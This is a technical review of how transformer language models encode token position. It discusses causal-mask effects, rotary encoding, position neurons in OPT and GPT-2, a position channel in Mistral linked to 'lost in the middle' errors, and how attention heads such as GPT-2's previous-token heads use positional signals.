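Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on distance alone only if the queries and keys carry no position themselves. Kim and colleagues prove that the causal mask already violates this condition in the second layer. They consider a transformer with no learned weights, no feed-forward part and random input vectors of length one. After one layer of attention and normalisation, the score between a query at position $i$ and an earlier key at position $j$ is

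$$s_{ij} = \frac{g(i)}{h(i)\,h(j)}$$

Here $h(j)$ is the typical length of the vector at position $j$ before normalisation. It decreases along the text because later tokens average over more predecessors. Later keys therefore get higher scores. They are also closer to the query, so the pattern resembles the preference for recent tokens that designers build into position encodings.

The effect is tiny at first. For unrelated input vectors, the formula gives the 50th token a score of 0.018 with the first token and 0.034 with the 49th, compared with 1 for its score with itself. In simulations, the pattern grew clearer by the third and fourth layers. Because these inputs have zero mean, the position means in this example are also zero, so a measurement based on averages would not detect that attention depends on position.

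Kim and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no position encoding. Its input vectors were nearly unrelated to one another, as in the simulation, but its second-layer scores had a much stronger position pattern than the weightless model's because the learned query and key matrices had amplified it. The researchers measured this on the first 50 tokens of documents, so the way documents typically open may account for a little of the pattern.

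In the simulation with rotary encoding, token pairs the same distance apart had equal attention scores without the mask and unequal scores with it. Kim and colleagues found the same distortion in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and the 2025 model Qwen3-8B. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that rotary encoding slightly weakens the influence of distant tokens in each layer, but that over many layers the mask counteracts this decay by giving early tokens more and more routes to later ones.

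Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position matters to attention in Llama 3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral models. They first predicted each attention score from the distance between query and key alone, with a separate free value for every distance, and then added the absolute positions of both. Adding the positions explained a further 25 to 31% of the variance for queries among the first five tokens, but less than 2% past the 25th token. Llama's overall figure was nearly the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the effect doesn't come from what documents tend to say at the start.

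Removing the causal mask cut the figure for the first five tokens to between 5 and 16%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the softmax, which sums over more terms at later positions, and the part that remained to position information in the residual stream. This division is doubtful because they fit the regression to scores before the softmax, which a layer's own mask cannot change. The mask must have affected those scores through the outputs of earlier layers, and so also through the residual stream.

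Some of the position effect that remains without a mask may come from the start marker. A model that has access to relative distances and can detect the marker can compute each token's absolute position from its distance to the marker. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the marker's input vector with that of a random token removed 40% of the remaining effect at the first five positions.

### Does position lead in these models?

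Song and Zhong also computed the top-direction ratio and the stable rank for Llama 2 (rotary encoding) and BLOOM (ALiBi). These are selected figures for web text.

| Column in their tables | Ratio, Llama 2 | Stable rank, Llama 2 | Ratio, BLOOM | Stable rank, BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 52.2 | 0.01 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
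| 11 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The columns are hard to match to layers. Song and Zhong label them 0 to 12, but the version of BLOOM they used has 24 layers and Llama 2 has 32. The columns could be the first twelve layers or a sample from the whole depth. Llama's stable rank changes abruptly in the last column, much as GPT-2's does in its final layer, which makes a sample more likely. Either way, the columns run from early to late layers within each model.

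There is almost no position signal at the input, as expected. After that, Llama's ratio of 0.15 means that the direction along which position varies most has about 2% of the variance of the first principal component. The squared ratio is also an upper limit on position's contribution to that component, so the component cannot mainly reflect position. BLOOM's average ratio of 0.30 gives a limit of 9%, and even its highest ratio gives only 35%. Neither model has a leading position direction like the one GPT-2 has through most of its layers.

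The strongest direction in Llama may be due to a few tokens with extreme activations, so these numbers do not show that position is weak among ordinary tokens. Song and Zhong dropped the first token of each sequence, but in Delisle and Tan's tests this did not always remove such tokens.

Such outliers could produce both of Llama 2's figures without any other position signal. Suppose that every text contains one outlier token, that all outliers point the same way, and that a fraction $f_t$ of texts have theirs at position $t$. If the outliers dominate the variance, then for texts of $T$ tokens

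$$(\text{top-direction ratio})^2 \approx \sum_t f_t^2 - \frac{1}{T}$$

If an outlier were equally likely to fall on any of the first 43 of 512 tokens, the ratio would be 0.146, which is Llama 2's value on web text in the early columns. The position means would all lie along the outlier direction, with a stable rank of 1.00. The ratio would also stay nearly constant from layer to layer, because the residual connection carries a large vector forward unchanged. Llama 2's ratio stays constant to within 0.01 from column 1 onwards.

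The first delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break, is a likely site for the outlier and often falls within the first 43 tokens. On code, where lines are short, Llama's ratio is 0.22, and the same calculation puts the outlier within the first 20 tokens. Wikipedia articles fit less well, because their ratio of 0.06 would spread the outlier's position over about 180 tokens, which is longer than a typical sentence. Song and Zhong did not look for outliers after the first token, so this remains a hypothesis, though it would be easy to check.

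The same doubt applies to BLOOM, but less strongly. Its ratio varies across layers, and its stable rank of about 1.3 in the middle columns means the position means could curve somewhat there. In the last two columns, the position means collapse onto a line as the ratio peaks. This could reflect a growing position signal or another outlier.

This objection applies less to Ning and colleagues' plots of the original Llama-7B, which show a long tail of early positions running into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues put a start marker before every passage, and in Llama-3.1-8B this confines most of the extreme variance to the first token. They also scaled each vector to length one, which limits how far any outlier can pull an average. Convergence as the context grows better explains the tail. The $1/t$ law predicts this convergence, which also fits Ruscio and colleagues' finding that absolute position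 matters mainly in the first 25 tokens. Rotary encoding could still contribute.

The cloud of later positions in Llama-7B may be partly noise. Ning and colleagues averaged over 64 passages, while Dong and colleagues used 32,000 samples and found that positions were evenly spread by TinyLlama's seventh layer. The smaller sample leaves about 500 times as much variance from content, which could hide a faint ordering of the later positions in Llama-7B.

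For more recent models, the evidence concerns attention scores. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ruscio and colleagues report a position share or a top-direction ratio, so their results don't show where position ranks among the principal components of Qwen3-8B or Llama 3. Ruscio and colleagues did remove the direction that best predicts a token's position in Llama-3.2-1B, which reduced the average effect of absolute position on attention by 3%. Switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%. They tested only one direction at one layer, but the result suggests that whatever position signal attention uses in that model is spread over many directions.

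## Neurons and single channels that track position

Single neurons can also track position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT, a family of open models from 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found feed-forward neurons that activate at certain positions regardless of the text. Like GPT-2, OPT adds a learned position vector to each token's input embedding, for up to 2,048 positions. Its feed-forward neurons compute $\max(0, \cdot)$, so each neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero.

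### Position neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues came across the first examples while counting neurons that never activate. Some turned out to activate only on the first few tokens. To search systematically, they ran full-length texts from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of program code. They then recorded the fraction of texts $f_n(t)$ in which neuron $n$ was active at position $t$, along with its overall frequency $f_n$. The mutual information between activation and position is

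$$I_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_n(t)\log\frac{f_n(t)}{f_n} + \big(1-f_n(t)\big)\log\frac{1-f_n(t)}{1-f_n}\right]$$

The mutual information between position and whether a neuron is active is zero if the neuron is equally likely to be active at every position. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the neuron is always on at half of the positions and always off at the other half. A neuron counted as positional if this value exceeded 0.05.

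The threshold is fairly low. A neuron active on 34% of tokens in the first half of the text and 66% in the second half would just pass, although most of its behaviour depends on something else. Yet a neuron active on exactly the first ten tokens scores only 0.03, so the threshold would exclude some of the neurons that prompted the search.

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons by how their activation frequency changes along the text.

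| Type | Activation frequency | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Rises and falls repeatedly | Most common type below 6.7 billion parameters, absent in larger models |
| Range indicator | Near 0 at some positions and near 1 at others, usually with a single cutoff | Common in smaller models, lost between 13 and 66 billion |
| One-sided | Reaches only 0 or only 1 | More prominent in the largest models |
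| Other | Depends on position without staying at 0 or 1 | Not tied to a size |

In all three kinds of text, the clearest oscillating neurons are on throughout certain ranges of positions and off elsewhere. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of them. Their ranges have similar widths but start at different places, and all ten neurons are needed to cover every position. Each neuron switches on once and off once per cycle, so the combined pattern of all ten can distinguish up to twenty segments of a cycle. Range indicators can then show which cycle a token is in.

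Voita and colleagues plot the position-tracking neurons as dots, layer by layer, and give no totals. In most models, the number of these neurons rises and falls twice, once in roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest, where the patterns are weaker. They suggest that the early group helps the model detect short phrases and the later group helps it use longer contexts, but they did not test this.

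The 350-million-parameter model also differs from the others in applying layer normalisation after each attention and feed-forward part instead of before. It still has position neurons, but it has none of the permanently inactive neurons that are common in the early layers of the other models.

Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on absolute position, but their data allow other explanations. A larger model could spread the same signal over many neurons that each fall below the threshold. Training length may also matter. The 125-million-parameter model they trained themselves had strong position neurons after 50,000 batches, but oscillating ones were still absent at 150,000 and appeared only in the version trained for 300,000. Developers usually train larger models with bigger batches, which means fewer steps for the same amount of text.

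### How a neuron picks out a range of positions

A coil like the one in GPT-2's position table makes oscillating neurons easy to build. Let $u$ and $v$ span the plane of the circle and let $a$ point along the axis. The position part of the stream is then

$$p_t = r\cos(\omega t)\,u + r\sin(\omega t)\,v + ct\,a$$

Leaving aside the token's content and normalisation, a neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ then computes

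$$w\cdot p_t + b = A\cos(\omega t-\varphi) + Bt + b$$

The direction of $w$ within the circle's plane sets the phase $\varphi$, and the component of $w$ along the axis sets $B$. If $B$ is zero, the neuron is active once per turn, for a fraction $\arccos(-b/A)/\pi$ of that turn, which is half with no bias and a third with $b = -A/2$. Ten neurons with evenly spaced phases would produce the staggered ranges in OPT's second layer.

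If $A$ is zero, the neuron has a single cutoff position and is active only before it or only after it. Position vectors that lie on a straight line allow only this pattern, unless an earlier layer has already combined several cutoffs into a range.

This may explain why a 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained without position vectors had many strong position neurons, including ones with a single cutoff, but no oscillating ones. The causal mask alone tends to produce a signal that moves steadily in one direction along the text, and a cutoff is the easiest pattern to extract from such a signal.

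Write $o_n$ for neuron $n$'s output vector, $g_n(t)$ for its average activation at position $t$ and $\bar g_n$ for its average over all positions. The feed-forward part then changes the position means by exactly

$$\Delta\mathrm{pos}_t = \sum_n \big(g_n(t)-\bar g_n\big)\,o_n$$

Neurons whose average activation is the same at every position contribute nothing to the sum. Position neurons contribute most, and each adds its output vector over the range of positions where it is active. If these ranges overlap and neurons with neighbouring ranges have similar output vectors, the sum traces another smooth curve, possibly in new directions.

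Such neurons could therefore renew the position component and are obvious candidates for the source of the position signal that GPT-2's later layers seem to add.

### Position neurons in GPT-2, and the missing ablation

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found position neurons in GPT-2 as well. They compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, they looked for neurons in different copies that activate on the same inputs. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlations with neurons in the other copies exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In one copy of the medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small model.

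Position neurons, one family among these, follow a variety of patterns and sit mostly in the first three layers. Gurnee and colleagues found their presence somewhat surprising, because the position embeddings could supply the same vectors at the input with less variation between texts. One possible reason is that the first attention layer also uses these embeddings, so a signal meant to help later layers might interfere there, whereas neurons can add it afterwards.

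The position neurons found in GPT-2 are in the first three layers, but the model's leading direction is mostly position until about the eighth. These neurons could explain the signal's early growth but not its renewal in later layers. Weaker position neurons that the search missed, or attention heads, could contribute there. Position neurons are a more likely source of later renewal in OPT, where they reappear in the upper two thirds of the network.

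None of these studies removed the position neurons to see what happens to the position component. In the nearest attempt, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) set the outputs of all universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models to zero. This changed the models' predictions far more than removing the other 95% or so of neurons did, and the first layer mattered most. But the early layers also contain many universal neurons that detect particular words, and losing those could have caused the change. Nandan and colleagues left removing separate families of neurons for future work, and they measured only predictions, not position means.

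Ran-Milo and colleagues exchanged position signals and showed that GPT-2's first feed-forward block produces a position signal that later layers depend on. This gives some indirect support to the idea that position neurons maintain the curve over hundreds of tokens, but does not establish it. A direct test would fix each position neuron at its average activation, which removes its position signal but keeps its usual contribution, and then measure the position means in every later layer.

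### Position features from sparse autoencoders

Like neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder are each active on some inputs and inactive on others. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) examined a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for the vectors entering the first layer of GPT-2 small. Each of these vectors is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so they could test every token at every position.

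About 50 features depend on position, and almost none depend on both position and token. Before the autoencoder's cutoff at zero, each position feature roughly follows a sine wave. It rises above zero only once within the 128 tokens used to train the autoencoder, so it marks a single range of positions. The formula for a neuron on a coil predicts this when the text is too short to include a second turn. The first few positions each have one or more features of their own, while later positions share features, which matches the wider spacing of early positions in GPT-2's table.

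Past 128 tokens, the autoencoder's features become unreliable. Position features become active again far from their original range, and word features respond to the wrong words. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a text. GPT-2 handles these positions normally, so the failure is in the autoencoder. The coil may contribute, because positions a full turn apart have similar vectors.

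### Channels that rise or fall with position

Position can appear in a single coordinate of the residual stream as well as in a neuron, whose activation exists only inside one layer. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for coordinates whose average value rises or falls steadily along the text. They wanted to explain the "lost in the middle" error, in which a model uses a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is near the start or end.

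One study gave each model 2,000 random strings of length 1,000 and averaged the vectors at each position. It smoothed each channel with a 100-token moving average, dropped the first 30 positions because of their extreme values, and fitted a cubic curve. A channel counted as tracking position if its fitted curve rose throughout or fell throughout in more than a quarter of the layers.

This test is easy to pass by chance. A cubic fitted to pure noise is monotonic about one time in twenty, which would be roughly 200 of the 4,096 channels in a model like Mistral 7B. The residual connection carries the same noise forward, so a chance match in one layer could recur in many others. Yu and colleagues usually found dozens or hundreds of qualifying channels.

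They then ranked these by roughness,

$$\int |h''(p)|^2\,dp$$

where $h(p)$ is the channel's average value at position $p$, and kept the ten smoothest. The score does not adjust for how much a channel changes overall, so a nearly flat channel can also do well. Finally, they scaled each of the ten in turn and chose the one that gave the lowest loss on 100 retrieval problems.

The main example of a single channel that tracks position is channel 213 of Mistral 7B. In a test on random text, preventing tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the first 400 tokens sharply reduced the channel's values at tokens 400 to 600. Lowering the same tokens' rotary positions by 200 hardly changed the values. The channel therefore depends on how many earlier tokens the causal mask lets a token attend to, and very little on the rotary encoding. A version of TinyLlama with no position encoding also has a channel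 that tracks position.

### From a channel to "lost in the middle" errors

The main task in these experiments is key-value retrieval, in which the prompt lists pairs of random strings and the model must return the partner of one of them. Yu and colleagues gave Mistral 50 pairs and cropped the causal mask in the early layers, up to the eighth, so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to each other and the prompt's first token. Attention to that pair then increased in layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, and accuracy rose. A pair in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the start.

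Changing the pair's rotary positions worked less well. Giving it the last pair's positions helped somewhat, but giving it the first pair's positions made things worse when the pair was near the end.

The attention in layers 15 to 20 can have changed only because the residual stream from the earlier layers changed. Position is a plausible reason, since the cropped tokens resemble tokens near the start of a text. But cropping also keeps information from the other 49 pairs from mixing into the correct pair, which might make that pair easier to find.

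In a more specific test, Yu and colleagues changed only channel 213, subtracting 0.3 from it at the tokens of one pair in layers 15 to 20. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair. This happened for both the correct pair (the 26th) and an irrelevant one (the 36th), so the channel can draw attention to a pair regardless of its relevance. They do not report subtracting the same amount from a randomly chosen channel, which would show whether the effect is specific to channel 213.

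To reduce the bias, the method multiplies the chosen channel by a factor below one. A factor of 0 removes the channel, and a negative factor reverses its sign. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on retrieval from 140 pairs with the correct pair at five depths.

| Model | Channel | Factor | Unchanged | Channel scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,393 | −1 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4,283 | −1 | 71.0 | 53.9 |
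| Vicuna 7B | 2,393 | 0 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 4,923 | 0 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 213 | 0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 1,665 | 0 | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1,081 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 92.5 |
| MPT 30B | 6,926 | 0 | 50.7 | 65.9 |

The largest gain was 15.2 percentage points (often quoted as 15.2%), for both Gemma and MPT. Mistral did not improve on this task, and the larger Llama 2 model lost 17 points. On questions about a set of 20 documents, the gains were smaller, at most 9.3 points. Vicuna 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with further training, still has its position channel at the same coordinate.

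In Vicuna 7B, scaling the channel by a factor above one shifted attention towards the start of the prompt, and a negative factor shifted it towards the end. This is good evidence that the channel influences the bias, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause, because the method involves a good deal of tuning. Yu and colleagues chose the channel and the factor using problems from the same retrieval task, and chose the layers by experience. Without the calibration problems, document accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model for Llama 2 7B (30.1 against 31.3) and Gemma (26.5 against 28.0). Dropping the requirement that a channel be monotonic changed the result for only one of five models.

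The scaling affects only the attention from the prompt's last token, and only in the middle layers, because applying it everywhere made the models unstable. This suits a task in which the last token has to find one item, but it leaves the position signal in place for all other tokens. Average scores on LongBench, a broader set of long-text tasks, changed by at most 1.3 points.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect at this kind of retrieval, which leaves little to correct. But *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025), which lists their method among several earlier fixes, still finds a substantial gap between positions. In *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues gained up to 11.2% on key-value retrieval by adjusting the rotary encoding separately in each layer.

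A single channel is unlikely to be the whole cause of a transformer's bias towards the start and end of its input, because the bias appears before the model has learned to use any particular channel. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) proves that the causal mask and residual connections produce this bias in a transformer with random weights, and that it persists through ordinary training.

### How channels, neurons and principal components relate

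The two-word example used earlier to explain PCA shows how a single channel, a principal component and a neuron can all reflect one signal. In that example, the average vectors are (−3, −3) for early positions, (0, 0) for middle ones and (3, 3) for late ones. Both coordinates rise with position, so each is a position channel. The first principal component is the diagonal (1, 1), which combines them. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) and a bias of −5 is active only at late positions, where the two coordinates of either word sum to 6.

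A channel is one fixed coordinate, while a principal component is a weighted mixture of all coordinates, with weights that depend on the texts in the sample. A neuron applies a threshold to a learned direction, so it can respond to a narrow range even when the underlying signal changes smoothly. The rotation of the whole residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described would not change the neurons' activations or the components' variances, but it would generally eliminate the position channels, because each new coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones.

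For the same reason, a channel that follows position may contain little of the position signal. Setting one coordinate to zero in the example removes half of the position variance, but if the signal were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, zeroing one would remove only 1/4,096 of it. Such a faint trend can still be visible after averaging. Averaging over 2,000 strings and a 100-token window shrinks the random variation in a channel by a factor of about 450, so a trend only a hundredth as large as the channel's normal variation would stand out clearly.

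In GPT-2, a coordinate that mostly follows the circular part of the coil rises and falls as position increases, so it would fail Yu and colleagues' test even though it depends on position. Only a coordinate dominated by the coil's axis would pass.

The most detailed comparison of features with a curve comes from Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line. They found ten sparse features that each cover a range of counts, with about two active at a time and wider ranges at higher counts. The sum of these ten features closely reproduces the curve through the 150 average vectors, with slight kinks where a single feature dominates. The features and the curve therefore describe the same signal. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in Gemma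 2 and Qwen3 models. They found similar sets of features when the current token alone determined the quantity, but the representation was less orderly or had more dimensions when the model had to combine information from several positions.

It is less clear that any one direction in newer models matters as much as Yu and colleagues' channels. Ruscio and colleagues measured a 3% drop after removing one position direction from Llama-3.2-1B, but this figure understates the direction's role. They estimate that the residual stream supplies just 18% of the effect of absolute position on attention in that model, so the direction accounts for about a sixth of the part it could influence.

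## How attention heads use the position component

Position in the residual stream can affect an attention score through both the query and the key. Combine a head's query and key matrices into $W = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, and write $c_i$ for everything in token $i$'s vector apart from the global mean $\mu$ and the position mean. Leaving out layer normalisation, bias terms and $\mu$, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is a sum of four terms:

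$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W c_j + c_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j + c_i^\top W c_j$$

| Term | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Position with position | Token 300 attends to token 299 in every text |
| Position with content | Token 300 attends to full stops, whatever word it is |
| Content with position | The word "the" attends to the start of the text |
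| Content with content | A name attends to its earlier mentions |

Song and Zhong propose plotting these terms separately, because a plot of the attention weights shows where a head attends but not why. They leave out $\mu$ because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax. This justifies dropping $\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\mu$ and $c_i^\top W\mu$, which are the same for every key, but not $\mu^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j$, which differs between keys and can favour certain positions whatever the query is.

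### Neighbours, copies and induction

In Song and Zhong's example heads, the position-position term produces attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content-content term produces attention to earlier copies of the current token. Content also drives induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head attends from the second "A" to "B", and the model predicts "B". Song and Zhong conclude that induction heads match tokens rather than memorise distances. Position still has an indirect role, because an earlier head must record at "B" that "A" came just before it.

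To see how common attention to neighbours might be, they calculated the position-position term for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this time with $\mu$ added to each position mean. For each query, they checked which of the tokens up to and including the current one had the highest value. In more than 43% of heads, the current token had the highest value at over 80% of positions. Most of these heads are in the early layers.

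This test can't distinguish a term that peaks at the current token from one that keeps rising with $j$, because the causal mask removes all later tokens and leaves the current one with the highest value. Song and Zhong found that including $\mu$ helps heads pass the test, which would make sense if $\mu^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j$ tends to rise with $j$.

They also offer smoothness as a reason why so much attention is local. The ten slowest waves account for 99.9% of the position-position term, so if the term is highest at the current token, it must be nearly as high at neighbouring tokens. The same waves account for 91.2% of the full scores. Smoothness explains why attention spreads to nearby tokens, but the usual explanation, that nearby words are the most useful for prediction, is still needed to explain why the value is highest at the current token.

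### How heads can keep position and content apart

GPT-2's position and token vectors are nearly perpendicular at the input. The 30 directions along which position vectors vary most largely coincide with the directions along which token vectors vary least. The top few of these position directions also use only about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so adding the two vectors is similar to concatenating them.

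This does not by itself remove the two mixed terms, because $W$ can turn a position direction into a content direction. The weights must also keep the two apart, and Song and Zhong found signs that they do. They removed the diagonal of $W$, rotated the rest into the directions of the position means, ordered from widest to narrowest, and set small entries to zero. In many heads, the large entries that remained were concentrated in a block of about 20 by 20, which is less than 0.1% of the matrix. They summarise this as

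$$W = VLV^\top + D + \text{noise}$$

where the columns of $V$ are the widest position directions, $L$ is a small matrix and $D$ is diagonal. If $D$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and content is perpendicular to the position directions, the mixed terms vanish. The low-rank part then acts only on position, while $D$ gives tokens with similar content a higher score, or a lower one if its entries are negative.

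But the noise in this formula can't be negligible. Queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions, so $W$ has a rank of at most 64, while a nonzero multiple of the identity has rank 768. If a head compared tokens along 64 random directions, the diagonal entries of its $W$ would be about eight times as large as a typical off-diagonal entry. They would stand out in a plot but account for only 8% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The rest would look like noise, yet it would determine which aspects of content the head compares.

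Comparisons of the attention weights with GPT-2's position embeddings give mixed results. The first layer's query and key matrices, taken as a whole, align strongly with the directions in which the position embeddings vary most, but Wang found below-chance overlap for the layer's individual heads. Both results could hold if a few heads with large weights account for the strong alignment.

### Position as a window for averaging

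Because the softmax exponentiates a sum, each term multiplies the attention weight by its own factor. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this to split the attention of GPT-2's first layer into two factors. For a fixed query at position $i$,

$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{k_{ij}\,f(x_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} k_{il}\,f(x_l)}$$

where $f(x_j)$ depends on which token is at position $j$. The factor $k_{ij}$, the positional kernel, is the attention pattern that the head would have if all the tokens were identical.

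The split is inexact because layer normalisation mixes the two factors and Gibson has to approximate its effect. For the six heads he studied, the approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different tokens.

The heads in the first layer have three types of kernel. Some attend almost evenly to the whole text, some concentrate on the last few tokens, and six have a kernel that falls off gradually over roughly 50 tokens. The kernels keep nearly the same shape wherever the query is and depend only weakly on the current token. These heads therefore turn absolute position vectors into a preference based on distance.

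In the six gradual heads, position sets a window, and the head averages content within it. A wide window also makes the denominator in the formula vary less, as averages over large samples do. If attention covers 50 tokens evenly and the tokens are independent, the denominator's standard deviation is about a seventh of that of $f$ for a single token.

Gibson could therefore treat the denominator as fixed and estimate it from a single text. He could then predict from the weights which neurons respond to the surrounding passage. One such neuron distinguishes British from American English by adding up evidence from words like "colour" and "favorite". For the neurons he selected, the predicted and actual contributions of these heads had a median correlation of 0.95 over 1,000 texts.

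### Looking back a fixed number of tokens

A head that attends to the previous token needs more precision than a 50-token window provides. In principle, points on a circle are enough. Let position $t$ have the vector

$$p_t = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t)$$

and let the head's weights rotate the query back by the angle $\omega k$, leaving the key unchanged. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = r^2\big[\cos\omega(i-k)\cos\omega j + \sin\omega(i-k)\sin\omega j\big] = r^2\cos\big(\omega(i-j-k)\big)$$

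This peaks at $j = i-k$, exactly $k$ tokens back, and the same rotation works at every position.

The difficulty is that the peak is extremely flat. If the circle turns twice over 1,024 positions, $\omega$ is $4\pi/1024$, or about 0.012 radians. With $k = 1$, the previous token scores $r^2$, while the current token and the one two places back both score $r^2\cos\omega$. The difference is

$$r^2(1-\cos\omega) \approx \tfrac12\,\omega^2 r^2 \approx 0.000075\,r^2$$

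which is less than one part in 10,000. The fastest pair of the original transformer's fixed sinusoids turns by a full radian per token, which would give a difference of 46%. GPT-2's learned coil is far too slow for that.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) shows why a proof that a head can represent such a pattern may have little practical value. It models the score as a content term plus a position term. If the position vectors span $r$ dimensions, the possible position terms form a space of $r^2$ dimensions, which is 4 for a circle and 9 for a coil. A head counts as solving a task if the right token has the highest score, however small the margin. The rotated circle meets this standard, but the softmax would still divide attention almost equally between neighbouring tokens unless the scores were very large.

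### How previous-token heads pick out one token

In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other distance. Two of the clearest examples are heads 2.2 and 3.3 (layer and head, both counted from zero), which give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. Head 4.11 attends almost entirely to the previous token.

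These heads do not need precise position vectors at the input. Replacing each group of ten neighbouring rows in the position table with their average gives ten consecutive tokens the same position vector. All three heads still pick out the previous token, and the model still copies a two-word string in the right order with 99% confidence. Performance begins to break down only with groups of 50 to 100 rows.

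The finer information must come from the causal mask, possibly through the gradual heads in the first layer. An average over the last 50 or so position vectors changes at every token, even if the vectors change only every ten tokens. With groups of 50 or 100, the average would level off within each group, which might be why performance suffers with groups that large.

Running the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the mean vector shows the resulting position signal. At the input to the third layer, the signal is again a coil, in nearly the same three dimensions as the coil at the model's input (the principal angles are 8, 9 and 10 degrees), but it follows a different path through them. Such repetitive text is unusual, but the result is almost the same whichever token is repeated. So, at least in the early layers, the model adds new position signal mostly along the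 original directions.

Head 2.2 uses this signal as a slope. Its scores keep rising towards later tokens, past the current one, and the mask removes everything after the current token. On the circle, this corresponds to rotating the query a quarter turn forward, so that the score depends on the distance $d = i - j$ as

$$s = -A\sin(\omega d)$$

where $A$ is the scale set by the head's weights. Near the query, the score falls by about $A\omega$ per token. A peak one token back would fall by only $A\omega^2/2$ from its top to the next token, about 160 times less. To give each token three times the weight of the one before it, neighbouring scores must differ by $\ln 3$, or 1.1. A slope achieves this with $A \approx 90$, while a peak would need $A \approx 14{,}600$. The larger margin matters because some content leaks into the position directions and would swamp a tiny difference.

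A slope on the circle alone would fail over long distances, because the score reaches its maximum again three quarters of a turn back, 384 tokens away. The coil's axis can prevent this if the score also rises steadily along it, at a little more than a fifth of the circle's slope. Distant tokens then score lower than the current one.

The position term favours later tokens, so it still gives the current token the highest score. Head 2.2 and other early previous-token heads correct this with a content term that lowers the scores of tokens matching the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. These heads make a characteristic error when the same token occurs twice in a row, because they lower the previous token's score too. Such a head could easily pass Song and Zhong's test for a maximum at the current token, even though it mostly attends elsewhere.

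Head 4.11 works differently, because its scores peak sharply at the previous token. Averaging the position signal in groups of ten just before head 2.2 ruins that head's attention pattern, but the same averaging before head 4.11 has little effect. Head 4.11 seems to combine what previous-token heads in earlier layers have written, probably by matching content they copied from one token to the next. If so, not all attention to neighbours comes from the position-position term.

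Another test blocks attention from every fifth token to its predecessor in the first four layers. Head 4.11 then fails at those tokens, even though the position table is intact. This confirms that the head depends on earlier attention, but the block affects both the averaging heads and the early previous-token heads, so the test does not show which of them matters.

Changing what head 4.11 attends to can also change the model's output. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 normally continues "ninja" with "turtle" at 99% probability. Redirecting the head so that "pirate" attends to "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the most likely continuation at 65%, as expected if induction heads use head 4.11's record of which token came before. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, perhaps because other heads supply the same information.

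### Position and content in rotary models

Splitting the attention weight into a position factor and a content factor is harder in models with rotary encoding, because the rotation also acts on content. For a fixed query, a head could attend more to one word than another at even positions and less at odd ones. Gibson did a preliminary check of Pythia models and could not rule out this kind of effect.

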